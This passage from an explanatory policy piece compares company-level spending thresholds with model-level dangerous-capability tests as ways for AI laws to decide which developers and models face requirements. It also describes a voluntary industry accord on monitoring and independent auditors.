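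A spending threshold is simple to apply because accountants can check spending and the company knows its budget in advance. A company would find it hard to avoid the threshold without spending less on research, as long as the law adds up the spending of affiliated companies. But the threshold misses the small firm with the distilled model in the example, and it doesn't identify which of a large company's models need protection. A law that used spending alone would treat a rich company's harmless translation model the same as its best hacking agent.

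The White House's voluntary accord of 29 September also applies at the company level. The leaders of six technology companies committed their firms to monitoring their models' capabilities, working with outside auditors and setting up an independent committee to oversee the internal monitoring teams. After a meeting in December, the companies promised to create these teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. The accord covers only the companies that signed it, so a developer can stay outside it however capable its models are.

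A law can use company spending, or revenue as in the state laws, to decide which companies need secure facilities, internal monitoring and a process for finding unexpected abilities. It can then use tests for dangerous capabilities to decide which models need restrictions, including models from companies below the spending line. The law could require those smaller companies to run a test only if they release a model with a high index score, train on sensitive biological data, or receive a credible report that their model has a dangerous skill. The firm with the distilled model would then have to test the model's hacking skills, and the biology company would have to test its model too, but neither would need the compliance department of a company that spends \$20 billion a year.
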